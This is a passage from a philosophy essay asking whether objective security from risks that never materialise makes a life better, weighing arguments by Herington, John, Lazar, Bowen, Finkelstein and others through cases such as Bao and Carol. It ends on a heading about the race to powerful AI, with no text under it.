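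The right to this kind of security protects only basic interests, such as bodily integrity and standing in the community. A colleague who takes Adams's pens violates a property right, but Adams doubts that there is a further right to have the colleague care about not taking them. The right to security also allows some harm. Surgeons cut their patients open, but the patients are secure if the hospital takes proper care to avoid negligent and unnecessary injuries.

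Adams's main example comes from the law of evidence. A bus damages a car, and the only evidence of who owns the bus is that the Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the buses in the city. In experiments, most people refuse to hold the company liable on that basis, though they will rely on an eyewitness who is right 80 percent of the time. The chance of blaming the wrong company is 20 percent either way. Adams thinks a verdict based only on the company's share of buses violates its right to security, because the verdict does not properly guard against the possibility that the company is innocent.

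The right to security therefore guarantees that those with power over a person's basic interests will take suitable precautions against wrongfully harming her, not that she will have any particular probability of escaping harm. Even suitable precautions sometimes fail, so a court that takes them can convict an innocent person by mistake without violating her right.

Shared expectations help determine which precautions are suitable. Adams describes a laboratory technician in Massachusetts who had worked under the influence of illegal drugs, some of which may have improved the technician's performance. The discovery led to the dismissal of more than 24,000 cases. Adams thinks the dismissals reflected a judgement about which risks defendants should have to accept, not a finding that the tests were inaccurate.

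This account makes it plausible that bodily safety can be part of a rich good. If the people around me would hurt me whenever it suited them, I lack a kind of standing that matters even if it never suits them. But this standing is different from objective security. Suppose one landlord tests every smoke detector monthly, but a wiring fault that no inspection could reveal gives each tenant a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a fire each year. Another landlord has let all the detectors fail, but the building is so hard to burn that each tenant's annual risk is 1 in 100,000. The second landlord's tenants have a complaint about their right to security, even though they are a hundred times less likely to die in a fire than the first landlord's tenants.

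Adams similarly holds that people are right to see a small chance of harm from others in their community as a greater threat to their security than a larger chance of harm from a natural disaster. This view may be a good guide to what we owe one another, but someone choosing an apartment would also want to know how likely she was to die in a fire.

### Threats from nature

Shue's account covers some natural threats, because a society can guarantee food during a drought and treatment during an epidemic. The tenants' right covers fire for the same reason. These threats need not involve anyone who intends harm, but people left unprotected still lack something that others owe them.

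This makes it hard to use either account to show that Carol was better off than Bao, since Carol had no social guarantee that Bao lacked. If their society guarantees everyone heart scans and treatment, both women had that guarantee, and the mix-up at the laboratory was the kind of occasional failure it allows. If their society guarantees neither, Carol lacked this protection as much as Bao did, and happened not to need it.

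Some goods need robustness for reasons unrelated to other people's wills. Honesty, for example, depends on what a person would do herself. Adams points out that knowledge also requires more than true belief, since someone who reaches the truth by luck may not know it. So Herington's second objection does not exclude natural threats altogether. Perhaps health is also a good of this kind. A healthy heart beats today and would also cope with exertion, a fever or a bad fright. In that sense, Bao lacked health for ten years, even though her heart never failed.

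Southwood's test gives this suggestion only limited support. If Bao knew that her heart would keep her alive until forty, she might still prefer a healthy one, but this would be harder to explain than the slave's wish for freedom, because a healthy heart would not change her character or her standing with anyone else. Southwood also describes values with the opposite structure. Being lucky, for example, requires that the good things in a person's life would not have happened in other relevant circumstances. Bao, unlike Carol, was lucky in this sense. If Carol's life is better because of how well it would have gone in other circumstances, we need some reason to deny that Bao's life is better because of her luck.

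Even if health is valuable in this way, we can change the example. Suppose Bao's heart is healthy, but an unstable boulder on the hill above her house has a 30 percent chance each year of falling and killing her. Nobody knows about the boulder, and it doesn't fall. Her objective security is as low as it was with the heart defect, but she is healthy. If her life is still worse than Carol's, the value of health cannot be the reason.

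## Security as a condition for planning and for control over one's life

The boulder above Bao's house threatens any project she needs years to finish, even though it does not affect her health. Suppose she spends her thirties compiling a dictionary of a dying language and completes it just before her fortieth birthday. When she started, she assumed she would live long enough. She did, although her chance was only 2.8 percent. Some philosophers think a person in her position lacks something valuable even if all goes well, because she cannot properly plan or control her life.

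### Plans that take survival for granted

John (2011), in *Security, Knowledge and Well-being*, argues that physical security is part of a person's present well-being, and that its value goes beyond freedom from fear. Creatures like us, with limited knowledge and powers, need security to act as agents. John's Cambridge thesis, *Vulnerability, risk and disease* (2008), had already proposed assessing people's physical well-being by how secure they are, as well as by whether they have met their vital needs. A vital need is anything a person must have to function normally, such as food or a working heart.

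Herington reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

1. A person who lacks the capacity to make reasonable plans is worse off for it.
2. A person who cannot reasonably presuppose that she will meet her vital needs lacks this capacity.
3. A person whose vital needs are not objectively secure cannot reasonably presuppose that she will meet them.
4. Therefore, a person whose vital needs are not objectively secure is worse off for it.

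If the argument works, Bao was worse off than Carol throughout her thirties, and surviving did not make up for it. Similarly, someone who cannot read at thirty lacks an ability at that age, even if nobody sends her a letter that year.

Herington takes the idea of a plan from the philosopher Michael Bratman. For Bratman, a plan is a commitment to an end, and it can leave most of the steps open. A lecturer can plan to grade exams this afternoon without deciding which one to read first. But her plan must be means-end coherent. If she believes she can grade the exams only by collecting them from her office, she must intend to collect them. On Herington's reading, she must also believe that she will be able to. Her plan also presupposes that she will still be alive this afternoon, though she probably won't think about that.

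John adds that a plan is reasonable only if the beliefs it presupposes are likely to be true. Suppose a fire destroyed the lecturer's office last night and she has not heard. Her plan to collect and grade the exams is still rational, because her intentions and beliefs fit together, but not reasonable.

Bao's plans were rational in this sense, but whether they were reasonable depends on how long they would take. At any point in her thirties, she had about a 99 percent chance of surviving the next week, a 70 percent chance of surviving the next year, and a 17 percent chance of living to finish a five-year medical degree. Barring other obstacles, she was more likely than not to complete any plan that took less than about 23 months. So the argument goes too far if it implies that Bao could make no reasonable plans. She could reasonably plan a holiday, though not a project as long as the dictionary.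 Losing the ability to make reasonable long-term plans would still be a serious loss if reasonable planning is good in itself.

### The analogy with knowledge

John has to explain what is wrong with a plan whose presupposition turns out to be true and goes unquestioned. The explanation draws on reliabilism, which *Why Do We Value Knowledge* describes as the simplest and most popular of the theories that judge a way of forming beliefs by how well it produces true ones.

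Two nurses each take the temperature of a patient whose temperature is exactly 37 degrees. One nurse's thermometer works, and the other's is stuck at 37. Both nurses form a true belief, but on a reliabilist view only the nurse with the working thermometer knows her patient's temperature, even if neither nurse could tell the two thermometers apart. Philosophers call such theories externalist because they hold that facts outside the believer's mind help determine whether her belief is justified.

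John applies the same idea to security. People are secure if they have a "warrant" for believing that they will keep meeting their vital needs in every plausible future. They have this warrant if the state of the world would justify the belief, whether or not they have ever considered the matter. Carol, who assumes that she will live to forty, is like the nurse with the working thermometer, and Bao is like the other nurse.

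The analogy is not exact. Bao's heart was unreliable, but she got her belief about it from a laboratory that presumably seldom mixes up its results, so a simple reliabilist might say that the belief was justified, though false. To conclude that Bao lacked a warrant, John has to make the warrant depend on how likely she was to survive. Herington reads John this way, as requiring that survival be objectively certain or nearly so.

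The comparison with knowledge also raises a familiar difficulty. *Why Do We Value Knowledge* describes theories on which the point of forming beliefs is to have true ones, and justification is a means to that end. On these theories, it is hard to see what justification adds to a belief that is already true. The nurse with the broken thermometer has the right temperature on the chart and will treat the patient as well as if the thermometer worked. Similarly, if a sound heart matters to Bao's plans only because it makes them more likely to succeed, it adds nothing once the dictionary is finished. John's argument therefore works only if reasonable planning is good for its own sake.

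### Dina and Bao

Herington argues that objective security is neither sufficient nor necessary for the good of being a planner.

He introduces Dina to show that it is not sufficient. Like Ava, Dina believes that she has a 30 percent chance of dying each year, but her heart is healthy and she has plenty of evidence that it is. (Dana had a better reason for the same mistake, because her laboratory sent her the wrong result.) Ava and Dina make only short, sketchy plans. They have some happy moments, achieve very little and die at the same age, and their lives look the same from the outside. John's view implies that Dina was nevertheless better off than Ava, because her vital needs were secure. Herington thinks this is wrong, since the same belief kept both women from planning. People have to plan with the beliefs they have, so Dina does not benefit directly from the fact that she would have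 been right to plan further ahead if she had believed she could.

| | Can she make rational long-term plans? | Would such plans be reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| Ava | no | no |
| Bao | yes | no |
| Carol | yes | yes |
| Dina | no | yes |

John says that the capacity to make reasonable plans, rather than the plans themselves, contributes to well-being. He could therefore reply that Dina had the capacity and failed to use it, like a good swimmer who stays out of the water because she is convinced she will sink. But a swimmer who cannot give up that conviction gets little from her capacity, and Dina seems to be in the same position.

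A better reply is that Dina's case does not refute the argument. The argument's conclusion is that people who lack objective security are worse off, which does not imply that everyone who has it can plan. John could accept that a planner needs both a sound heart and the belief that she has one. John would then have to give up the claim that successful planning depends on the warrant and not on what the planner consciously believes, but Bao would still be worse off than Carol.

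Bao is therefore the more important case. She formed long, complicated and coherent plans and carried them out. Herington accepts that reasonable plans are useful beforehand, because they are more likely to succeed. But he thinks our interest in planning for its own sake is an interest in being rational planners, and Bao was as rational as Carol.

### Why planning might be good in itself

Herington supports this with three accounts of the value of planning, none of which seems to require that plans be reasonable.

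One of them, which he draws from the philosopher David Velleman, appeals to self-knowledge. Planning to do something partly consists in believing that you will do it, so a person with plans understands her own actions and what kind of agent she is. Herington argues that facts about the outside world are irrelevant to this knowledge. Whether or not her heart was healthy, Bao knew that she intended to write a dictionary.

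Another account appeals to achievement, which requires planning. According to Herington, the standard theories say that an achievement is valuable because the person exercised their will or practical reason. Bao exercised hers as fully as Carol did.

Bratman holds that planning allows people to govern themselves over time. When someone makes overlapping plans and carries them out, she connects her earlier self to her later one, much as Bentham thought expectation joins the moments of a life. Bao at thirty-nine was finishing what she had begun at thirty, and this connected her earlier and later selves regardless of how likely she had been to get that far.

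John might object that a plan that succeeds by luck is a lesser achievement. This is sometimes true. If an archer shoots badly and a gust carries the arrow into the centre of the target, she has not achieved much. But if another archer shoots well on a day when gusts are likely, and the air happens to stay still, she hits the target because of her skill, even though she was lucky with the weather. Bao was lucky in the same way. She survived to do the work by luck, but she chose the words and wrote the definitions herself, and her achievement is no smaller because she might have died before finishing.

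John can make a better case with the self-knowledge account. If planning to do something involves believing that you will do it, a planner has a belief about the future as well as about her own intentions. At thirty, Bao knew that she intended to finish the dictionary, but she didn't know that she would, because her belief was true only by extraordinary luck. Carol may well have known that she would finish her own projects. So if planning is valuable partly because it gives people knowledge of what they will do, Bao had less of that good.

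This seems to me to be the most that John's argument can establish, and it's a small difference between two lives.

Bao's belief was true but, unlike Carol's, it wasn't knowledge. Anyone who thinks this made Bao's life worse has to explain why knowledge is more valuable than true belief, a problem reliabilists already face.

### Planning without being sure

Herington concludes that believed security is what planners need. He argues that Ava and Dina cannot make complex plans because neither expects to live to carry out a plan that takes longer than a year or two.

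Daemen objects that plans can be conditional. Someone who says "if I find a caring partner, I am going to start a family" has a real plan, even if she does not believe she will find a partner. The plan would be irrational only if she believed she would not find one. Daemen cites Bratman, who holds that a person can rationally intend to do something without believing she will do it, but normally not while believing she won't. Ava can therefore plan for next year as long as she does not believe she will be dead by then.

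This works well for short plans, because a 70 percent chance of living another year leaves Ava plenty of room to intend things. It works less well for a five-year degree, because someone who gives herself a 17 percent chance of finishing may believe that she won't. Even if she keeps an open mind, the degree is a poor use of the little time she probably has. Daemen's objection suggests that Ava's belief mainly makes long plans unwise rather than incoherent. Either way, she is worse off, because she gives up things she would in fact have lived to enjoy.

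In *Disadvantage* (2007), Wolff and de-Shalit make losses of this kind central to a theory of what it is to be badly off. They start from the capability theory of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which is about people's "functionings" (what they manage to do and be, such as being well nourished or having a job) and their opportunities to achieve them. Wolff and de-Shalit think people need a "genuine opportunity for secure functioning". Two workers may earn the same wage this year, but if one has a permanent contract and the other could lose her job next month, they are not equally well off.

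Daemen reports that Wolff and de-Shalit describe several ways in which insecurity holds people back. People who think they are at risk pay for precautions such as taxis, and stress can damage their physical and mental health and make them less able to play or plan. A temporary worker may turn down a better flat and put off having children. These losses are real even if her employer keeps renewing her contract until she retires.

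But she suffers them because she knows her job is not permanent. If a clerk had told her by mistake that it was, she would have taken the flat. A government would still have good reason to count her as disadvantaged, because it has to decide whom to help before anyone knows who will lose a job. But that does not settle how well her working life went if she never lost the job and never learned of the mistake.

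### Lazar's interest in being secure

In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) defends security with an argument that does not depend on planning alone. The argument concerns the risks that people impose on one another, and "security" means the robust avoidance of wrongful harm.

In Lazar's main example, a demolition worker, Allie, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, nobody had seen or heard anything, and Allie thought there was a 1 percent chance that the building was occupied. In the other, she heard a voice that could have come from a television, and thought the chance was 80 percent. Lazar argues that Allie wrongs Bruce more seriously in the second version. She shows him more disrespect and does more damage to his interest in being secure, because she is willing to go ahead even though anyone inside would need to be very lucky to be spared. If she had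 exposed another man to the same risk and he had escaped unhurt, she would have damaged his security as much as Bruce's.

Lazar gives three grounds for people's interest in security. Security brings peace of mind and allows people to plan. It makes them less dependent on luck, and so gives them more control over their lives. And it often consists in other people's goodwill towards them, which Lazar thinks is good for them even if they never need help.

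Lazar calls peace of mind and planning contingent benefits of security. Lazar thinks that, because nobody can know the future, people cannot in practice enjoy these benefits without being secure. That may be true of most people most of the time, but Bao enjoyed both for ten years without being secure. The case for objective security therefore has to rest on control or on other people's dispositions.

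### Control and closed doors

Lazar argues that autonomy is good in itself, and that it includes control over whether your most important interests are satisfied. If you avoid harm only by luck, you lack this control.

But a person can be secure without having control. An airline passenger has no control over the plane but is very likely to land safely, while a solo climber who controls every move may well fall. Carol was safer than Bao, but she had no more control over her own survival. She had done nothing to make her heart healthy, and she could not have kept it healthy by an act of will.

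The legal philosopher Oberdiek connects risk with autonomy differently from Lazar, and Bowen examines both accounts. Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. A trap takes away the option of stepping somewhere, even for people who never go near it, and enough traps would leave a person with nowhere to go. Losing options in this way matters if, as Raz held, people choose autonomously only when they have an adequate range of valuable options.

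Bowen illustrates the idea with a woman who chooses between two doors without knowing that one is locked. She picks the unlocked one and never finds out. On Oberdiek's view, her choice was not autonomous, because she had only one real option. Bowen points out that other theories of autonomy imply otherwise. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti, for instance, asks whether a person chose something because she had no acceptable alternative, and whether the choice fits her considered view of her own desires. The woman at the doors thought she had two good options, so she can pass this test.

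Even if Oberdiek is right about locked doors, many risks do not remove any options. Bowen's main example, like Smith's, is Russian roulette played on a sleeping victim, in this case a woman who escapes unhurt. It is hard to name an option that she lost. Death would have taken away all her later choices, but she survived, and the next morning she was as free to choose as before.

The same is true of Bao. If the woman at the doors had tried the locked one, it would not have opened, whereas Bao tried to write a dictionary and finished it. Her heart defect made it very likely that she would lose this option, but she never did.

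### People who cannot plan

Bowen also objects that it is plainly wrong to play Russian roulette with a baby, even though infants cannot plan or make autonomous choices. The same goes for people with severe cognitive disabilities or late-stage Alzheimer's disease. If risk were harmful only because it interferes with planning or autonomy, exposing any of these people to a pure risk would not harm them, but exposing a healthy adult would. Bowen finds this difference implausible.

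Someone might answer that the baby will plan one day, and that the gun threatens this future. Bowen replies that killing the baby would take away its chance of an autonomous life, but a gun that does not fire leaves that chance intact.

This is a strong objection to Bowen's main target, the view that planning or autonomy explains why it is wrong to impose risks. It is weaker against the claim that Bao was worse off than Carol, because both were adults with plans. John could hold that insecurity deprives planners of something that babies do not yet have, just as censorship deprives readers of something. The wrong done to the baby would then need another explanation, such as the disrespect that Herington sees in imposed risks. Bowen does more damage to John's argument by agreeing with Herington that a planner needs only to believe she is free from risk.

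### Other people's dispositions

Lazar's remaining argument is that people are better off when those around them are reliably disposed not to threaten them, to protect them, and to remedy any harm that occurs. Bowen doubts that such dispositions affect a person's well-being unless she has a valuable relationship with the people who have them. If a woman's husband would let her drown to save himself some trouble, her marriage is worse than she thinks, even if she never falls into the water. It is much harder to believe that her life is worse because a stranger on another continent, whom she will never meet, would do the same.

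Lazar could reply that strangers do have a relationship, as equal members of a moral community, and that this standing is good for them. The reply is most convincing when applied to people who deal with one another regularly. Daemen suggests that workers value a permanent contract partly as a sign of recognition and trust, and an employee might reasonably want her employer's goodwill even if she were certain to keep her job without it.

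Bowen also objects that Lazar's third ground covers only risks that come from people. A falling tree hurts just as much whether the wind or a neighbour brought it down. Yet on this ground, the risk of its falling is bad for the person below only if it reflects someone's attitude to her. The ground therefore doesn't cover the risks from Bao's heart defect and her boulder, which reflect nobody's attitude.

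The demolition example raises a similar doubt even where people are responsible for the danger. Bruce was inside the building in both versions, and Lazar allows us to suppose that his objective chance of being killed was the same in each. The versions differ in how great a risk Allie thought she was taking, and Bruce has a stronger complaint against her in the second. Lazar adds that objective probabilities might also bear on a person's security, but the example depends on Allie's willingness to risk Bruce's life.

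## Whether lost security makes a life worse when no harm follows

Bao carried out her plans as well as Carol did, and her heart defect did not reflect anyone's ill will. But many people would rather have Carol's life, which is a simpler reason to think that Bao was worse off. If objective security adds nothing to a finished life, this preference needs another explanation.

### Choosing between finished lives

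People who prefer Carol's life may still be imagining the decade as if its outcome were undecided. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, tries to remove this distraction by comparing two possible lives for a woman called Abby. Her birth date, death date, experiences and successes are the same in both, but in one she runs a higher risk of dying early. Adler asks why Abby would prefer the safer life for this reason alone, and thinks only someone with quite idiosyncratic preferences would care about the difference.

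A preference is easy to hold when it requires no sacrifice, so it helps to add a trade-off. Suppose Bao has one more week of holiday during her thirties than Carol, and we know that both women live to forty. Anyone who thinks objective security is an important part of well-being should still choose Carol's life, because on that view ten years of security must be worth more than a week of holiday. Many people who first preferred Carol's life would probably now choose Bao's. Those who still prefer Carol's need to explain what she had that was worth more than the week. They can't answer that she was more likely to reach forty, unless they think this likelihood was worth having in addition to the years themselves.

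Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, thinks lost security makes a life worse even when no harm follows. In an example that Adler quotes, an airline neglects its planes, and one of the two engines on your flight stops in midair. You find out only after you leave the plane. Finkelstein thinks you are worse off than passengers who flew in a sound plane.

As with the drunk driver's near miss, you could resent the airline's carelessness whether or not it affected your well-being. You also learn what happened and may be afraid to fly again. If instead no inspection could have found the fault and nobody ever learned that the engine stopped, you would be in the same position as Bao, and the example would give no new reason to think she was worse off.

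### Wanting to be free of risk

Finkelstein also has an argument that does not depend on examples. Other things being equal, people prefer a lower chance of harm to a higher one. Getting what they prefer benefits them, and not getting it sets them back. A risk therefore sets back the person exposed to it, even if the harm never occurs. Finkelstein calls this conclusion the Risk Harm Thesis.

The argument assumes that satisfying a person's desires is at least part of what makes her life go well. Hedonists, who think that only experiences matter, would reject it because Bao's experiences were the same as Carol's. But Herington argues that it fails even if we accept a desire theory of well-being, whether the desires that count are the ones people actually have or the ones they would have if they were fully informed.

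If actual desires count, satisfying a mistaken desire can benefit someone. In Herington's example, a person wants to drink what is in a glass because she thinks it is a delicious chardonnay, but it is an awful sherry. It seems odd to say that she benefits from drinking it.

Herington also doubts that a satisfied desire can benefit us if we never learn that it was satisfied. Suppose you notice an attractive stranger on the subway and want the stranger to find you attractive too. The stranger does, but neither of you shows it, and you get off at different stops. Herington thinks getting what you wanted made you no better off. To avoid counting such cases as benefits, some desire theorists require that a person also believe her desire is satisfied. But Bao wanted to be safe and believed she was, so on their view she was as well off as Carol.

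Bowen partly defends actual desires. Someone with an unsuspected allergy to cherries wants a slice of cherry pie, eats it and has a reaction. A desire theorist can say that getting the pie was good for him in one respect but bad overall, because the reaction frustrated many of his other desires. This seems right, since he would have been even worse off if the same reaction had come from a pie he didn't want. Bowen admits that this reply may not work for every mistaken desire.

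The subway example is not decisive either. In a case by Feinberg that Adler discusses, a woman devotes thirty years to building an institution, which collapses a month before she dies. Her friends hide the news from her, and she dies contented. Many people would say that her life went worse because her work failed, though she never knew it. If so, Bao's ignorance doesn't show that her danger didn't affect her well-being. But an important difference is that the founder wanted her institution to succeed and it failed, whereas Bao wanted a sound heart so that she could go on living, which she did until the accident that also killed Carol.

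### The fully informed adviser

Many philosophers prefer to count the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. Herington points out that an adviser who knew everything about Bao's life and wanted what was best for her would know that the defect would never affect her. The adviser would have no more reason to want the defect gone than Adam's guardian had, in Rowe's example, to pay to remove a risk that a perfect predictor had declared harmless.

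Bowen replies that a person can be fully informed before a choice without knowing how it will turn out. If the cherry allergy causes a reaction only half the time, someone who knows about the allergy and how often it strikes has all the information he needs to decide about the pie. He would still want to avoid the risk. In the same way, an adviser who knew that Bao's defect had a 30 percent chance of killing her each year, but not that she would survive it, would want her to have a sound heart. (If the world is deterministic, someone who knew every present fact could work out the outcome, so Bowen suggests requiring only that the adviser be reasonably well informed.)

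This shows that well-informed people can coherently want to be free of risk, but it gives less support to the claim that Bao's finished life was worse. We gave the adviser more information than Bao had because missing facts can make people want the wrong things. The most important fact about the defect is whether it would kill her, and once she has reached forty, there is no obvious reason to keep it from the adviser. An adviser who doesn't know the outcome can tell us what Bao should have wanted at thirty. That is an ex ante judgement, and Herington already agrees that she had strong reason to want Carol's heart.

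### Wanting safety for the sake of something else

Bowen defends Finkelstein's argument against Herington's dilemma but rejects it for another reason. People want some things for their own sake and others only because of what they lead to. Bowen calls the second kind of desire derivative and argues that satisfying such desires does not in itself make anyone better off.

In an example Bowen takes from the philosopher Chris Heathwood, Dan wants it to snow in the mountains so that he can go skiing. It snows, but he doesn't go. The snow seems to have done him no good, even though he wanted it.

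Bowen also compares two worlds in which you want an apple and get it. In one, you can reach the apple from the ground. In the other, you need a ladder and find one nearby. It is hard to believe that you are better off in the world with the ladder, but you would be if satisfying a derivative desire, such as the desire for the ladder, were good for you, because you would have satisfied two desires instead of one.

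Bao's case is more like one in which you need a ladder to reach an apple and can't find one, but the apple falls into your hands anyway. Your desire for a ladder is frustrated, but you have lost nothing, because you wanted the ladder only to get the apple. Likewise, if Bao wanted to be free of risk only so that she would not die, being at risk did not matter in the end.

Bowen argues that wanting safety for its own sake, as some people perhaps do, would look odd. In Bowen's example, a woman called Bloggs would receive enough compensation for a certain harm to make her indifferent between suffering it and escaping it, and the compensation would also cover any anxiety. If she still wanted to avoid the risk of the harm, her desire would look very odd. Our usual desire to avoid risk does not look odd, and Bowen infers that this is because we have it for the sake of avoiding harm.

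We cannot apply the same test to Bao, since nobody can compensate a dead woman. Bowen accepts that a few people may want safety for its own sake. On a desire theory, a risk could be bad for them even if it came to nothing. Two women with the same undetected defect and the same ten years could then differ in well-being only because one of them cared about risk as such. A desire theorist might accept this, because on such theories what is good for people depends on what they care about. Even so, this is much weaker than Finkelstein's claim that exposure to risk makes people in general worse off.

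In the continuing debate about desires, Zhou (2024) defends Finkelstein's approach in *Undesirably risky affairs*. Zhou argues that people exposed to unwanted risks can suffer harm, but describes this view as widely unpopular.

Someone could avoid the dispute by adding objective security to the list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. Adler replies that none of the leading theories of this kind includes freedom from risk, at least when risk means how often a certain kind of event leads to death. The list may be incomplete, so his reply doesn't refute the proposal. But anyone who adds security must say how much it is worth, and every answer raises problems.

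### Counting the same danger twice

Bowen's Magnitude of Harm Problem applies to any view on which risk is itself a harm. Suppose someone exposes Iris to a 0.5 chance of an electric shock and Jonas to a 0.25 chance of the same shock, which would reduce either person's well-being by 100 units. If risks are harms, greater risks should be greater harms. To illustrate, Bowen calculates the harm of a risk by multiplying the probability of the shock by the well-being it would take away, which gives 50 for Iris and 25 for Jonas.

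If neither of them gets a shock, Iris is worse off than Jonas, as people who think Bao was worse off than Carol would expect. But if both get a shock, Iris has lost 150 units and Jonas 125. This seems wrong, because they suffered the same shock and seem equally badly off. If compensation were proportional to harm, Iris would also be entitled to 20 percent more than Jonas.

The result is even harder to accept when nobody is to blame. Suppose lightning injures two hikers in the same way, one on an exposed ridge and the other in a valley, where a strike was much less likely. It would be strange to conclude that the hiker on the ridge suffered the greater harm.

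One could reply that when we call the two harms equal, we are thinking only of the shocks and forgetting the risks. Bowen answers that even when we ask explicitly whether Iris suffered more harm than Jonas, all things considered, it still seems that she didn't.

Finkelstein anticipated the problem and proposed that when the harm occurs, it absorbs the harm of the risk. Iris and Jonas then each lose 100 units if they get a shock, and lose 50 and 25 units respectively only if they escape it. Placani's *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (2017) argues that deliberately exposing people to risk without their consent can harm them. According to Bowen, Placani endorses the same solution as Finkelstein.

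Bowen's objection is that this gives the right totals only by changing the cost of the shock.

| | Iris (0.5 chance) | Jonas (0.25 chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss if there is no shock | 50 | 25 |
| Total loss if there is a shock, without absorption | 150 | 125 |
| Total loss if there is a shock, with absorption | 100 | 100 |
| Difference the shock makes, with absorption | 50 | 75 |

With absorption, the shock leaves Iris only 50 units worse off than if she had escaped it, but leaves Jonas 75 units worse off. The same shock therefore seems to do less damage to the person who was in greater danger. This becomes absurd at higher probabilities. If someone has a 0.99 chance of the shock, the risk alone leaves her 99 units worse off and actually getting the shock adds only 1 more, so she would have almost no reason to care whether she escaped.

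A defender could say that the shock still does 100 units of damage to each of them, even though it makes a smaller difference. In familiar cases with the same structure, one gunman shoots a woman just before another would have shot her. He seems to harm her, although she would have been no better off without him. Bowen accepts the comparison but asks why the harm of a risk should overlap with the harm it threatens in this way.

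The most natural answer is that people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid harm, so the risk stops mattering once the harm has occurred. But this implies that frustrating the desire to avoid risk was never a harm in the first place. Appealing to dignity doesn't help either. If exposing someone to a greater risk is more disrespectful, Iris has suffered more disrespect than Jonas, and the shock does not reduce it, so she would still have suffered the greater harm overall.

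The best response to the Magnitude of Harm Problem may be to assign much less harm to a risk than Bowen does. If the harm were a tenth of Bowen's figure, Iris would lose 105 units and Jonas 102.5. Our intuition that they are equally badly off may not be precise enough to rule out such a small difference.

There is another reason to choose a small figure. At thirty, Bao could expect to live only about 2.3 of the next ten years. If a risk were as bad as its expected loss, and each year were equally good, Bao would have been as badly off as a woman with Carol's life who died at thirty-two. Hardly anyone would believe that, since Bao lived to forty.

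The Magnitude of Harm Problem is a serious objection to the view that objective security is a large part of well-being, but a weak one if security is only a very small part. However, the smaller the part, the less it can justify the strong preference for Carol's life that made it attractive to count security as part of well-being.

### Herington's verdict

Herington concludes that objective security is not basically good for a person ex post on any of the main kinds of well-being theory. Felt security is basically good on any theory that values pleasant states of mind, and believed security on any theory that values rational planning or achievement.

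If the laboratory had given Bao the right result, and no doctor could have helped her, her life would have been like Ava's. So on Herington's view, the mistake was, surprisingly, lucky for Bao given that she survived, because it gave her ten calm years in which she could make long-term plans. Laboratories should still report results correctly, because they cannot know in advance which patients will survive, and some patients may find a treatment.

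Herington mostly replies to the arguments for objective security. He shows that some rely on implausible theories and that others support believed security instead, and he leaves it to his opponents to find a better argument. This does not prove that none exists. Bowen goes further by giving a reason to reject any view on which a risk is itself a harm. Together, their arguments make it reasonable to think that Bao's life was as good as Carol's, or at most slightly worse.

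### Good at the time

A defender could give up the claim about whole lives and say only that Carol was better off than Bao at particular times. Perhaps Carol's sound heart was good for her at thirty-five, even though it did not make her life as a whole better.

This avoids some of the objections. If the future is open, then when Bao was thirty-five, not even the best-informed adviser could have known that her heart would last. Stefánsson's account of objective probability fits well here, because it depends on the best judgement anyone could have made at the time. The Magnitude of Harm Problem also disappears if the harm of a risk isn't counted in the lifetime total. Iris and Jonas each lose 100 units over their lives, though Iris is worse off while they are waiting.

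Bowen's point about derivative desires still applies, because at thirty-five Bao presumably wanted a sound heart to stay alive. Another difficulty is that other things that are bad for people at a time usually make their lives at least slightly worse. A month of toothache does, even if the sufferer later forgets it. If Bao was worse off than Carol on every day of those ten years, and never better off, it is hard to see how their lives could have been equally good.

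The defender might answer that security, unlike comfort, is good only in relation to what may happen next. But then the claim that Carol was better off at thirty-five seems to mean only that she had better prospects, which nobody denies.

### Important only beforehand

One could also accept that security matters only ex ante. Adler distinguishes a risk's importance for deciding what to do from its importance for judging how good a completed course of events was. If two policies differ only in that one leaves somebody with a higher risk of early death, the other is normally better, even if the risk takes nothing away from a life that escapes the harm.

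None of the objections in this debate counts against this position. Unlike the fully informed adviser, people deciding what to do don't know the outcome. A derivative desire can still be an excellent guide to action, as when someone who can't reach an apple wants a ladder. And the harm of a risk is not added to the harm that follows, so nothing is counted twice.

Objective security also keeps most of its practical importance under this position. Repairing the decayed levee would reduce the expected number of deaths from 2 a year to 0.1. The council should repair it for that reason, and the decision would not be a mistake even if a perfect predictor later revealed that the old levee would have held.

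But accepting this position means conceding the original dispute about Bao, because it gives her no reason at forty to regret having lived with a risk that never harmed her. It also cannot support the claim that the town behind the levee lost a shared good beyond what its residents lost.

### A right to protection

Finally, someone could hold that security is something people can demand from one another or from their government, rather than part of anyone's welfare. Bowen defends a view of this kind about risks that people impose, using an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Williamson compares a ball at the bottom of a hole with one balanced on the tip of a cone. Both are at rest, but a slight breeze would knock the second ball off. Bowen suggests that people have a right to have their well-being protected like the ball in the hole, so that others could not easily have harmed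 them.

On this proposal, a person can have a right against an act if it would make her worse off in at least one close possible world, by enough to justify imposing a duty. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping woman violates this right even if she wakes up unhurt, because in a close possible world there was a bullet in the chamber.

Bowen keeps this kind of safety separate from well-being to avoid a circular definition. People have a right to the safe protection of their well-being, and if that protection were itself part of well-being, it would be defined in terms of itself.

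The objections to security as a part of welfare do not apply to this view. On this view, we can say that whoever exposed Iris and Jonas to the shock wronged Iris more, even though both suffered the same harm. It doesn't matter whether Iris wanted safety for its own sake, or whether a fully informed adviser would have cared about a risk that came to nothing.

Other philosophers also explain how imposing a pure risk can be wrong without calling the risk a harm. Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, start from the observation that if it is wrong to do something, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it. They think this is plausible whatever makes the act itself wrong. Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, also tries to connect why it is wrong to risk something with why it is wrong to do it. On this kind of approach, playing Russian roulette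 on a sleeping person is wrong because killing her would be wrong, whether or not the risk itself harms her.

A right to protection does not cover Bao's heart defect, which nobody imposed on her, but the view is relevant to the many dangers that other people create or could reasonably prevent. Herington himself allows that we may have moral or political obligations not to leave others exposed to grave risks. If a council knows the levee is decaying, can afford to repair it and does nothing, the fact that the levee is still standing thirty years later does not excuse the council's inaction.

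## Whether the race to powerful AI has already made the world less secure

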